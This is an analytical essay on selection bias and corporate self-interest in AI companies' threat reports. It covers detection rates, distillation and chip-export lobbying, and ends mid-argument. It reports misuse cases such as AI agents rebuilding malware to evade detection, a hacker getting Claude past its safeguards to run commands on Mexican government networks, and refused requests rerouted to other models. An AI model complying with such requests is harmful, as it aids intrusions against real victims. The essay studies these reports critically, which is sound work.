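# Selection bias and self-interest in AI companies' threat reports

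## What AI companies' threat reports are and how they are made

An AI company's threat report is a published account of misuse of its models that the company found and acted against. Most cases concern hacking, fraud or influence operations (covert, coordinated attempts to sway public opinion, often through fake accounts). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has issued such reports since February 2024. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini, also publish them. The reports describe material that hardly anyone else can see, because a criminal's conversation with a chatbot is stored on the provider's servers. Critics nevertheless object that the cases are unrepresentative, that the companies publish them to advance their own policy and sales goals, and that outsiders cannot check them.

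### The three series

OpenAI's series began on 14 February 2024 with *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, published alongside a technical post from Microsoft. The report covered five hacking groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. Their requests were fairly mundane: translating technical papers, finding bugs in code, reading up on satellite and radar technology, and drafting text for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware). OpenAI closed the accounts and concluded that GPT-4, its best model at the time, added little to what attackers could already do with ordinary tools.

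Three months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five propaganda campaigns. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported over 40 networks, or about two a month, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The reports became narrower in 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, contained seven case studies. The June report had two, the August report had one, and OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from 8 October, had two.

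Anthropic publishes less often and at greater length. Its *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) has March 2025 in its title but appeared on 23 April. A second report followed in August 2025, and a third, about a single espionage campaign, in November. Anthropic's next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), appeared ten months later, on 10 September 2026. Vicens and Baptista (2026) confirm that date in their Reuters story, *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*. The report covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

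Google's Threat Intelligence Group, a team of security analysts, publishes a tracker roughly once a quarter. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, covers more than the other companies' reports because it also draws on the group's work for organisations that hackers have broken into. In one of its main cases, criminals were planning mass attacks through a previously unknown software flaw. Google inferred from the style of their code that an AI model, though probably not Gemini, had helped them find and exploit the flaw.

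### What a case contains

OpenAI usually sorts a case under four headings: actor, behaviour, completions (what the model produced) and impact. In the first case in its October 2025 report, under "actor", OpenAI tied a set of accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because it had seen the users post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for such groups. Under "behaviour", it reported that ChatGPT refused direct requests for malware, so the operator asked for building blocks and probably assembled them elsewhere. Under "completions", it listed the resulting code. Under "impact", which covers both the company's response and the operation's effect, OpenAI reported that it had disabled the accounts and passed technical indicators to industry partners, and that it had found no evidence that the model gave these people abilities they could not have got from public sources.

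OpenAI also scores influence operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure from the Brookings Institution. Category One means the activity stayed on a single platform. None of the five campaigns OpenAI reported in May 2024 scored above 2.

Anthropic writes longer narratives and gives each group a number with the prefix GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". It often appends indicators of compromise, which are technical traces (such as a domain or a file fingerprint) that others can use to look for the same attacker. It also tries to judge what it calls uplift, or ["how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI"](Anthropic).

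 Its investigators look for this in the speed, scale and depth of an operation.

### From detection to publication

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the steps its investigators follow: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt and strengthen. The case of a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006, from the September 2026 report, can illustrate these steps.

Leads come from automated detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. Anthropic does not state which of these led to GTG-20006. Investigators then reviewed the activity and found an espionage operation that ran largely on AI agents. Some agents tested the group's malware against security products, then rewrote and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Others registered domains and sent phishing emails. The human operator mostly adjusted the agents' instructions. Anthropic identified more than 20 target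 organisations, concentrated in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and reported that the group had copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components.

The next step is attribution, the judgement of who was behind an operation. Anthropic worded its attribution carefully, calling it "consistent with public reporting" that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, the industry's name for a group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It cited a Russian-speaking operator with the handle "JackPoterz", and methods and targets typical of Russian state espionage. Companies often don't name anyone. In October 2025 OpenAI found Korean-language accounts whose activity overlapped with published research on North Korean hackers, but declined to make its own attribution.

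Anthropic disrupts an operation by banning the accounts involved. It also uses what it learned to strengthen its policies and its classifiers, the automated filters that flag suspect use. After one malware case in August 2025, for instance, it introduced new methods for detecting when users upload, modify or generate malware (Anthropic, 2025).

At this point the company has dealt with the case, and it decides separately whether to tell the public. Anthropic lists a sixth step, "Share", which applies "when relevant" and covers governments and partner firms as well as the public. In its first report, OpenAI promised to inform the public "when warranted". Neither company explains there how it decides what is relevant or warranted.

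Anthropic has also changed how it describes the cases it selects. In spring 2025 it called them "representative of broader patterns" (quoted in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models*, 2025). In September 2026 it wrote that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and presented them as the most notable and novel it had found. Each description may well be accurate for its own report, but anyone looking for a trend across the two reports is comparing different kinds of sample.

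### What investigators can and cannot see

A provider can see what users type, what the model returns, which files they upload, and account data such as the registration email, network address and hours of activity. Users are sometimes candid about what they do. OpenAI found that some people in a Cambodian romance-scam network had given their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

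Events off the platform are much harder to establish. The same scammers' messages suggested that they were working on hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. Similarly, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, notes that Anthropic banned the accounts described in its first report but could not confirm whether anyone had used the results.

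Influence operations are easier to follow because they post their material publicly. In October 2025, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Investigators searched for a hashtag named in the report and found it on several sites, with videos that had single-digit views and a meme that had at most 108. But OpenAI thought its evidence was probably incomplete, since the user also claimed that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts.

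AI companies can see more of an attack when their model carries it out. GTG-20006 used AI to run commands on victims' systems and sort stolen data, so parts of the intrusion passed through Claude. In a 2025 malware case, by contrast, the Russian-speaking operator took code away, and OpenAI could no longer see what happened to it.

### Closed and open-weight models

All of this depends on the model being closed. Users can reach a closed model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, only through a provider's servers, so the provider can log and block use. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, in which case its developer can't read the prompts or ban the user. The user in the Takaichi case described operations that relied on local copies of the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen.

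A developer also cannot easily recall such files. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of "uncensored" open models and their use in crime, found that 33% of the models it identified had spread to additional hosting platforms. Criminals' advertising does not reliably show which kind of model they use. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed.

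### Why the companies say they publish

The most common reason for publishing threat reports is collective defence, so that when one company describes an attacker, others can recognise it. In at least one documented case, OpenAI credited Anthropic's reporting with helping it connect an actor it had banned a year earlier to an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed.

Anthropic also gives duty as a reason, writing in September 2026 that it has "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services" and that it hopes to give governments and civil society a clearer view of emerging threats. OpenAI's reasons have become more political. In May 2024 it wanted to promote "information sharing and best practices". *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) places the company's work within a mission to build "democratic AI" and says that OpenAI aims to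 help others resist foreign attempts to manipulate public debate and weaken democratic institutions.

### What a report can be evidence for

A reader might draw four conclusions from a threat report, each requiring different evidence. The easiest to support is that a kind of misuse exists, because one sound case is enough. For example, if Anthropic's account of GTG-20006 is accurate, at least one espionage group has automated the rebuilding of its malware.

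A list of cases, however long, doesn't show how common the misuse is. OpenAI's 40 networks are the ones it caught and chose to report, out of an unknown total. Broader claims about prevalence tend to rest on something other than a count. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, for example, takes its title from an assumption stated by John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group.

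It is even harder to tell whether misuse is growing, because that requires taking the same measurement at two dates. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the attack method it had documented the previous November "has now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". That may be right, but the set of actors a company investigates also changes with its staff, detection tools and number of users.

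Assessing how much difference AI made requires some idea of what would have happened without it. Companies mostly infer this from the conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic judged that one malware developer could not have built core components without Claude, while OpenAI found no new capabilities in its cases that October. Direct comparisons are rare. The Takaichi campaign is a partial one, since it apparently went ahead after the refusal. Another comes from a Russian network that generated seven tweets from a single prompt, six of which OpenAI traced. The most viewed got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least viewed got 57 from an account with 827. Account size probably explains the gap, but the comparison doesn't show how tweets written by hand would have done.

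The critics' three charges affect these conclusions differently. If the cases are unrepresentative, that mainly weakens estimates of how common misuse is and whether it is growing; a single case can still prove that something happened. The charge of self-interest concerns why a company published a case and how it framed it. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), for example, announces the November tracker together with a product, Google AI Threat Defense. If outsiders cannot check a report, they have less reason to trust any of it, including the basic facts.

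A reported case can be real even if all of the charges are true. GTG-20006 could be real and also exceptional, useful to Anthropic, and impossible for outsiders to verify in full. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, a commentary from the market research firm Forrester, takes roughly this position. It calls the reports marketing but argues that security teams should read them anyway, because only the model providers have that view of the attackers.

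## Which misuse the reports can and cannot see

Even the model providers see only part of what attackers do. An operation appears in a company's threat report only if the people behind it used that company's model, the company detected them, and the company then decided to publish the case. The chance of appearing is the product of three probabilities:

P(appears) = P(used the platform) × P(detected, given use) × P(published, given detection)

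If any of these is zero, the operation cannot appear in the report, however large it is. If any is higher for one group of actors than for another, the report will tend to overrepresent that group.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 operations worldwide use AI and 400 of them use company A's model. Of those 400, 80 are Chinese. Company A catches half of the Chinese operations (40) and an eighth of the other 320 (40). Half of the operations it detects are therefore Chinese, although only 20% of those on its platform are.

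Company A knows nothing about the other 600 operations. The Chinese share of all 1,000 operations could therefore be anywhere from 8% (80 operations, if none of the 600 is Chinese) to 68% (680 operations, if all of them are). Better detection on A's own platform would not narrow this range.

Detection skews the Chinese share of A's cases only if A catches Chinese operations and others at different rates, however low those rates are. If A caught an eighth of all operations, it would find 10 Chinese ones and 40 others, and the Chinese share would be correct at 20%. But A's platform has one Chinese operation for every four others, and A is four times as likely to catch a Chinese one, so it detects equal numbers of each. Publication can skew the share again. If A wrote up eight of its Chinese cases and two of the others, 80% of the cases in its report would be Chinese.

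There is some reason to think real detection rates differ in this way. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services in China, so a user there breaks a rule just by logging in. In two of the biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, researchers in countries that Anthropic did not name used Claude to work on toxins. Anthropic's biological filter let most of the work through because it targets known catastrophic weapons, but Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its regional rules. The same project in a country where Claude is available might never have led to a ban.

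Anthropic also searches harder in some places than in others. It reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This review is more informative than a list of alarming cases because it includes harmless work too. But Anthropic doesn't describe a similar review of institutions elsewhere.

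But users in blocked countries often hide behind VPNs and resellers, which makes them harder to catch. Stolen access keys also make users harder to catch. One French-speaking hacktivist used them to run a month-long campaign, which mixed the traffic with that of the keys' legitimate owners. So it isn't clear which countries' misuse the reports overstate, if any.

Anthropic acknowledges that the cases it publishes are skewed, saying that the September cases "aren't typical misuse." Of the six weapons cases in that report, three came from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen. Anthropic doesn't claim that half of all weapons-related misuse is Chinese, and nobody could infer that from these six cases.

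### A trend among banned accounts

A larger sample does not remove the problem. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk out of 100, with up to 35 points for the actor's intent, skill and evasiveness, up to 35 for how much the model and its interface could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 for the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

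Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the same work, describes the 832 accounts as "just a subset" of those the company banned. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify what each user had done. This probably favours users with long coding sessions, which tend to leave a fuller record than a few questions in a chat window. Four in five of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

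Guru and colleagues conclude that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing and that their actions carry higher risk. The 33% and 56% figures can't show that the number of actors is growing, because they are shares rather than counts. The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the number of actors, since a single fake-news producer in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts in the September report.

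The second half is more plausible, but changed detection could explain some of the rise, and Guru and colleagues concede that better detection "may have contributed". In the first half of the year there was about one riskier account for every two low-risk ones. In the second half there were about 1.3 riskier accounts for every low-risk one. If the mix of people misusing Claude had not changed at all, Anthropic would need to have become roughly two and a half times better at catching or documenting riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones. That is a large improvement for one year, so detection probably doesn't explain the whole rise. But a smaller improvement combined with a real change in behaviour would produce the same figures, and the published data do not show how much each contributed.

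Part of the score depends on what the model can do, so the same person making the same requests might score higher after switching to a better model. That would be a real increase in risk, but it wouldn't mean that more dangerous people had started using the models.

Most of the 832 accounts used AI to prepare attacks. 560 used it to write malware, while only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network. Anthropic also points to a change over the year, as the use of AI to find valid accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9% and its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. This fits with attackers relying on AI at later stages of an attack. But the figures come from the same 832 accounts, so they would also shift if Anthropic had become better at spotting activity inside networks. Running one fixed set of detectors over both halves of the year would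 be a better test.

### Have attackers moved to local models?

For anyone who uses only a privately run open-weight model, the first probability in the formula is zero for every provider. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, a comment on OpenAI's June 2025 report, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) called such reports a "brief window" and predicted that within a year the actors would run their models locally and "we won't have this kind of visibility".

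Some later evidence supports this. The user in the Takaichi case, whose colleagues relied on local models, described an effort that appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI learned of it only because this user also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports.

But many actors kept using the companies' own models. In June 2026 OpenAI described two Chinese influence operations that had used ChatGPT to criticise American technology policy. It called this "ironic" and said it could not tell why they had not used Chinese models. Anthropic's September report describes users from Chinese police and state security, and Iranian propaganda officials who used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get access. It also describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying and failing to reach an unreleased Claude model. People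 satisfied with the models they could download would be unlikely to go to this much trouble.

So the forecast was wrong if it meant that nearly all operators would move to private models. The weaker claim that many have moved remains untested, and threat reports can't test it because those operators don't appear in them. If half of all operators had moved by 2026, the other half could still have supplied every case in the companies' reports.

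Many actors also combine the two, so a provider may see only one phase of an operation. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on local models on the service's premises, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant. In another case, a China-based defence researcher ran a private model alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defences.

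Refusals can also move misuse to another company's model, where the first company can't see it. Anthropic found a platform that let life scientists in blocked countries use Claude covertly, including virologists working on ways to make a virus more transmissible. When the platform's developers noticed that Claude was refusing some requests, they set the platform to send those to a competitor's more permissive model. Stronger safeguards may have limited what Claude contributed to the research, but they also meant that Anthropic saw less of it.

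The same case shows that companies can miss misuse of closed models too. The platform reached Claude partly through a "zero data retention" service, which does not keep the content of requests. Filters can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators have much less to read afterwards. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the platform's users kept reaching Claude through such services.

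Occasionally a provider sees requests that people meant for another company's model. Anthropic reported that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days. It said that DeepSeek had done something similar, and that the forwarded traffic included requests from someone handling data from an agency tied to Russia's defence ministry. Such leaks depend on what other companies do with their customers' requests, so they are weak evidence of how many people misuse Chinese models.

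### Two cases that outsiders found

The role of chance is even clearer in a hacking campaign that was under way in May 2026. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who had set up an AI agent, powered by DeepSeek's model, to find and attack vulnerable systems. The hacker tried to break into more than 460 targets, using both automated and manual attacks. The automated attacks did not fully compromise any of their intended targets. The manual ones took data from three organisations and let the hacker run commands on 11 other systems.

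Unit 42 found the operation because the agent made a mistake. On a command from the hacker, it started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed the whole workspace, including target lists and session logs, to the internet. A more careful setup would have kept the workspace private.

The hacker used DeepSeek's hosted service, so the requests went through DeepSeek's own servers. Much like OpenAI or Anthropic, the company could have logged the activity and acted on it. Unit 42 mentions no warning, ban or report from DeepSeek, so the case shows a provider's silence. Anyone can also download DeepSeek's models and run them privately, but this case is not an example of that and doesn't show how much misuse takes place on private machines.

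American companies saw less of the operation. The hacker's Claude Code history contained ten entries, mostly connection tests. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its models had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign when Unit 42 shared its findings. OpenAI had detected part of the operation, but the detailed public account came from a security company that had found the rest by chance.

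Attacks on Mexican government bodies raise a harder question for Anthropic, because the hacker used Claude for much of the work. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the Israeli start-up Gambit Security made the case public on 25 February 2026. Gambit said that an unknown hacker had used Claude for about a month, starting in December 2025, to break into federal and state systems, and had stolen 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Claude first warned the hacker about apparent malicious intent, but then complied and executed thousands of commands on government networks.

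Gambit seems to have found the case before Anthropic did. Its researchers came across the hacker's Claude conversations in material that was public online. An Anthropic representative said that the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, and that Claude had refused some of the hacker's requests during the campaign. Claims Journal does not report that Anthropic claimed to have detected the campaign first. OpenAI thanked Gambit for getting in touch and said that its own tools had refused the hacker's requests, but Gambit said that ChatGPT had given the hacker useful advice.

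Parts of Gambit's account are disputed. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied that hackers had got into its systems. Gambit also had a reason to seek attention, since it announced $61 million in funding on the same day. Still, Anthropic confirmed that the hacker had got past Claude's safeguards, so there is little doubt that the misuse happened, though the full list of victims remains in doubt.

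The Mexican breach falls within the period that Anthropic's September report covers, but the report's text does not mention it. Anthropic gives no reason, though perhaps it saw no need to repeat a case that was already public. The accounts may be among the 832 in the earlier study, but outsiders cannot tell because that data is anonymous. Anyone relying on the September report alone would miss one of the year's best-known cases of Claude misuse. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, does list the breach in its public monitor of AI incidents, as *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026). Schneier also passed on the news in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* (2026), nine months after predicting that this kind of visibility would soon end.

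### What other sources add

Defenders of the reports can reply that nobody has to rely on a single company. In the invented example, company A could not see 60% of operations, so the possible Chinese share spanned 60 percentage points. If company B hosted another 300 operations and knew which were Chinese, the range would shrink to 30 points. Companies also find cases through outside tips. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a Kenyan influence operation, and a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian influence, led Anthropic to one in the Central African Republic.

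Researchers could use the overlap between two companies' lists to estimate how many operations both have missed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A knows of 80 operations, B knows of 60, and 12 are on both lists. B has then caught 12 of A's 80, or 15%. If B catches 15% of all operations, its 60 cases imply a total of 400. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, but companies that exchange tips will have more cases in common, which makes the estimated total too low. The estimate also leaves out any operation that neither company had a chance of seeing.

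Google can detect a wider range of misuse because it doesn't rely only on activity in Gemini. It also draws on its own research and on Mandiant, its business for investigating break-ins. For example, the AI-built exploit that Google reported in May was probably made without Gemini, but the code contained tutorial-style explanations and a made-up severity rating, which are typical of language models. Google found similar traces in malware aimed at Ukrainian organisations, where comments in the code described whole blocks as unused filler. In principle, this method can also catch people who use open-weight models in private.

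Mandiant's evidence also has a selection problem. Victims have to notice a break-in before they call in investigators, who can detect AI use only if the attacker leaves signs of it. An attacker who deletes the comments from AI-written code may still appear in Mandiant's files, but with no record of AI use.

All these sources combined would still miss misuse that a provider fails to detect, misuse that it detects but doesn't disclose, and most misuse on hosted services whose owners publish nothing. Private use is hardest to find when it leaves no public trace. A break-in may leave malware behind, and propaganda has to be posted somewhere, but a security service that uses a local model to sort its files on dissidents produces neither. Anthropic learned about the Malian platform because the consultant used Claude to build it. If the consultant had used a local model instead, no AI company would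 have had anything to report.

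## Whether timing and framing follow the companies' interests

When an AI company does have a case to report, it still decides when to publish and what to stress. Critics suspect that it makes these decisions with its own policy and sales goals in mind. Their argument has three premises:

1. The company gains if a certain belief spreads.
2. Its report spreads that belief.
3. Without that gain, the company would have published at a different time, included different material or stressed different points.

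Outsiders can use lobbying letters, testimony and product announcements to learn what a company wants, and hearings and news stories to see who has taken up its findings. It is harder to show that the company would have reported differently if it had less at stake. That would usually take internal records, such as drafts, the date investigators finished a case, or a list of cases the company finished but never published. Without those, outsiders can only compare the report with another company's work on the same subject, or with the same company's reports on cases where it has less at stake.

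### Distillation and chip exports

A policy interest is easiest to see in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

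Anthropic also used the post to argue for US export controls on advanced AI chips. Some people take Chinese labs' rapid advances as evidence that the controls don't work. Anthropic replied that these advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", and that extraction on this scale requires advanced chips. In its view, distillation therefore strengthens the case for controls. Anthropic stands to gain from the controls, since they hold back its Chinese competitors.

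The US government also took up the accusation. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic had used the same adjective in February. A State Department cable, described in TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*, asked American diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments and named the same three companies Anthropic had.

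The timing of the companies' reports on distillation suggests that self-interest may have played a part. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia AI chip. The Commerce Department turned this into a rule on 13 January 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). On 12 February OpenAI sent a House committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models (Seetharaman and Arámburo, *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*, Reuters, 2026). Google published its own findings on distillation the same day. Anthropic followed 11 days later, and the next day members of a House subcommittee questioned an official about H200 sales. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs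 of Claude distillation* cites Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research institute RAND, who suggested that one possible reason for going public then was to build a case against Chinese companies getting more chips.

There are other explanations for the date. Anthropic published six weeks too late to influence the January rule, although it could still hope to influence how officials applied it. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, says DeepSeek was reportedly preparing a major new model. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had been raising the problem privately since shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The companies also had few legal options. Lawyers cited by TechInformed doubted that a lab owns the copyright in its model's outputs. Without copyright, a lab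 is left to enforce its terms of service or turn to politicians and the public. Anthropic didn't say when it first detected the three campaigns, so outsiders can't tell whether it waited for a convenient moment.

Google's report described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. It blamed distillation on "researchers and private sector companies globally", named no country as the source, and treated the practice as intellectual property theft that mainly threatens model developers. Anthropic, by contrast, treated it as a threat to national security. The two companies may have faced different attackers, which could explain why only Anthropic named Chinese labs. But that wouldn't explain Anthropic's passage on chip controls, which is a policy argument the company could have left out without changing any of its findings.

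The difference between the two reports was easy to miss in Washington. In written testimony to a House committee in April, Mahmood (2026) said that all major American AI companies, including Google, had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks, citing one of Google's trackers. If that tracker was the February edition, it doesn't support the claim about China.

So the critics are probably right about emphasis in Anthropic's case, since a company with no position on chip controls would hardly have added a section about them. Anthropic may have done so for commercial gain or out of conviction. On 2 December, six days before Trump's announcement, Chhabra (2025) had already testified for Anthropic in the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. Anthropic had also given up some business by refusing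 to serve companies majority-owned from restricted countries such as China. But it both believes in the controls and benefits from them, so either motive would have produced the same post.

### How much distillation explains

There is good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models, and not all of it comes from the companies. Reuters drew on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to train their models on the output of American models (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

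The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies and listed which models each had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies called distillation "the core" of these companies' development strategy, as quoted in Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). Two days later Anthropic published its September threat report, which accused seven China-based labs and linked the largest campaign to Alibaba, according to a news story carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. The seven included Xiaomi, which the agencies had not named, so Anthropic did not simply repeat the advisory. But the two accounts are not fully independent, because Anthropic had said in February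 that it was sharing technical evidence with the authorities.

China rejected the accusations the day after the September advisory, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Its embassy in Washington had earlier responded that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. The technique is standard, and Anthropic acknowledges that labs routinely distil their own models, but it objects to a competitor using false accounts to do so.

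Sources disagree more about how much distillation has helped Chinese models than about whether it has helped. Reuters cited an unnamed US official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several. The AI newsletter Interconnects tried to estimate the effect from Anthropic's numbers. If each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (word fragments), Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, one of the datasets used to refine Olmo 3, an open model that the newsletter's author worked on, had 20 billion. The author thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model but didn't consider it a crucial factor, partly because large-scale reinforcement learning requires a lab to generate most of the data with its own model.

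DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were under 1% of the total, and the newsletter Interconnects predicted they would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. It suggested that Anthropic listed DeepSeek first because Americans know its name. That may be right, but the order could also reflect volume, since Anthropic listed the three companies from fewest exchanges to most.

Claude's answers are computed on American servers, so distillation lets a lab with few chips use computing power it doesn't have. If this replaces much of the computing power the lab would otherwise need, distillation weakens export controls, which is how Reuters presented it. Anthropic's conclusion about chips follows only if a lab still needs many advanced chips of its own to make use of the answers, and Anthropic gave no figure for that. In a policy paper from May 2026, Anthropic named three reasons why Chinese models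 had come close to American ones: talent, loopholes in the export controls, and distillation. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accused the company of ignoring contrary evidence when it writes papers like this one.

### The campaign against data centres

In June 2026 OpenAI reported on Chinese propaganda about data centres, which the company needs for its own business. It called one of the two operations in the report the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign, and thought the people behind it probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centres and AI for higher electricity bills. They also asked it for comic strips about a power grid operator's auction prices, based on reporting in a real regional newspaper.

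OpenAI has lobbied for faster construction. In *Support for H.R. 4776*, Park (2025) wrote to a House committee on the company's behalf to back a bill that would speed up permits. A letter to congressional leaders, posted on OpenAI's website, presents computing capacity as a matter of national security. The company would benefit if people came to associate opposition to data centres with Beijing.

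OpenAI's own assessment of the impact works against that impression. The Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020 before joining the company as an investigator, measures how far an operation spreads, rather than how many people it persuades:

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | Several platforms or several communities, but not both |
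| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

OpenAI gave its lowest rating to the report's other operation, which criticised US tariffs and technology policy. It published no category for the data centre campaign but found "no evidence of meaningful breakout". Because it also said the material appeared on several platforms, a strict reading of the scale would probably put the campaign in Category Two.

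OpenAI also called the debate legitimate and wrote that the Chinese operation tried to exploit "existing public concerns" about energy prices. It described claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised as "entirely false", but did not say this about the claims on electricity prices. A company that only wanted to discredit opponents of data centres could have written a much more damaging report.

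OpenAI's May 2024 report also covered campaigns that hardly anyone noticed, so publishing another was not unusual. The later report's emphasis is harder to explain without the company's interests. The data centre operation also targeted Chinese dissidents abroad, including Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li". The other operation spread antisemitic tropes, harassed dissidents and wrote for audiences in Taiwan. OpenAI could have emphasised any of this, but it chose a title about "AI debates in the US" and described AI infrastructure as a foundation of American technological leadership.

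There is a reason for that choice unrelated to OpenAI's business. Since 2022, researchers have documented fake pro-China accounts attacking Western rare-earth mining companies, which compete with an industry that Beijing considers strategic. OpenAI argued that AI companies had now become targets of the same kind of attack. If so, the attacks on AI were the most newsworthy part of the case, and an outside researcher might have led with them too.

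### Threat reports as advertising

Threat reports can also help to sell a product. Jones (2025) argued this in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, published by the news outlet Semafor the day after Anthropic released its November 2025 espionage report, whose evidence outside experts have disputed. Jones wrote that the hackers' choice of Claude over a Chinese model highlighted Anthropic's technical lead, and that disclosing the case made the company look responsible. But Jones also noted that research on other industries suggests scandals put customers off, and that vague or repeated disclosures can make them sceptical. The article gives no sales figures, so it shows that a commercial gain is plausible but doesn't measure it.

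More systematic evidence comes from the older cybersecurity industry, whose companies also publish reports on attackers. *A tale of two cybers* analysed 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, of which 629 came from commercial security companies and 71 from independent research centres. The researchers expected commercial reports to favour novel techniques, wealthy victims and attackers that American customers already feared. They also expected companies to neglect attacks on activists, journalists and charities, because these groups can't afford expensive protection.

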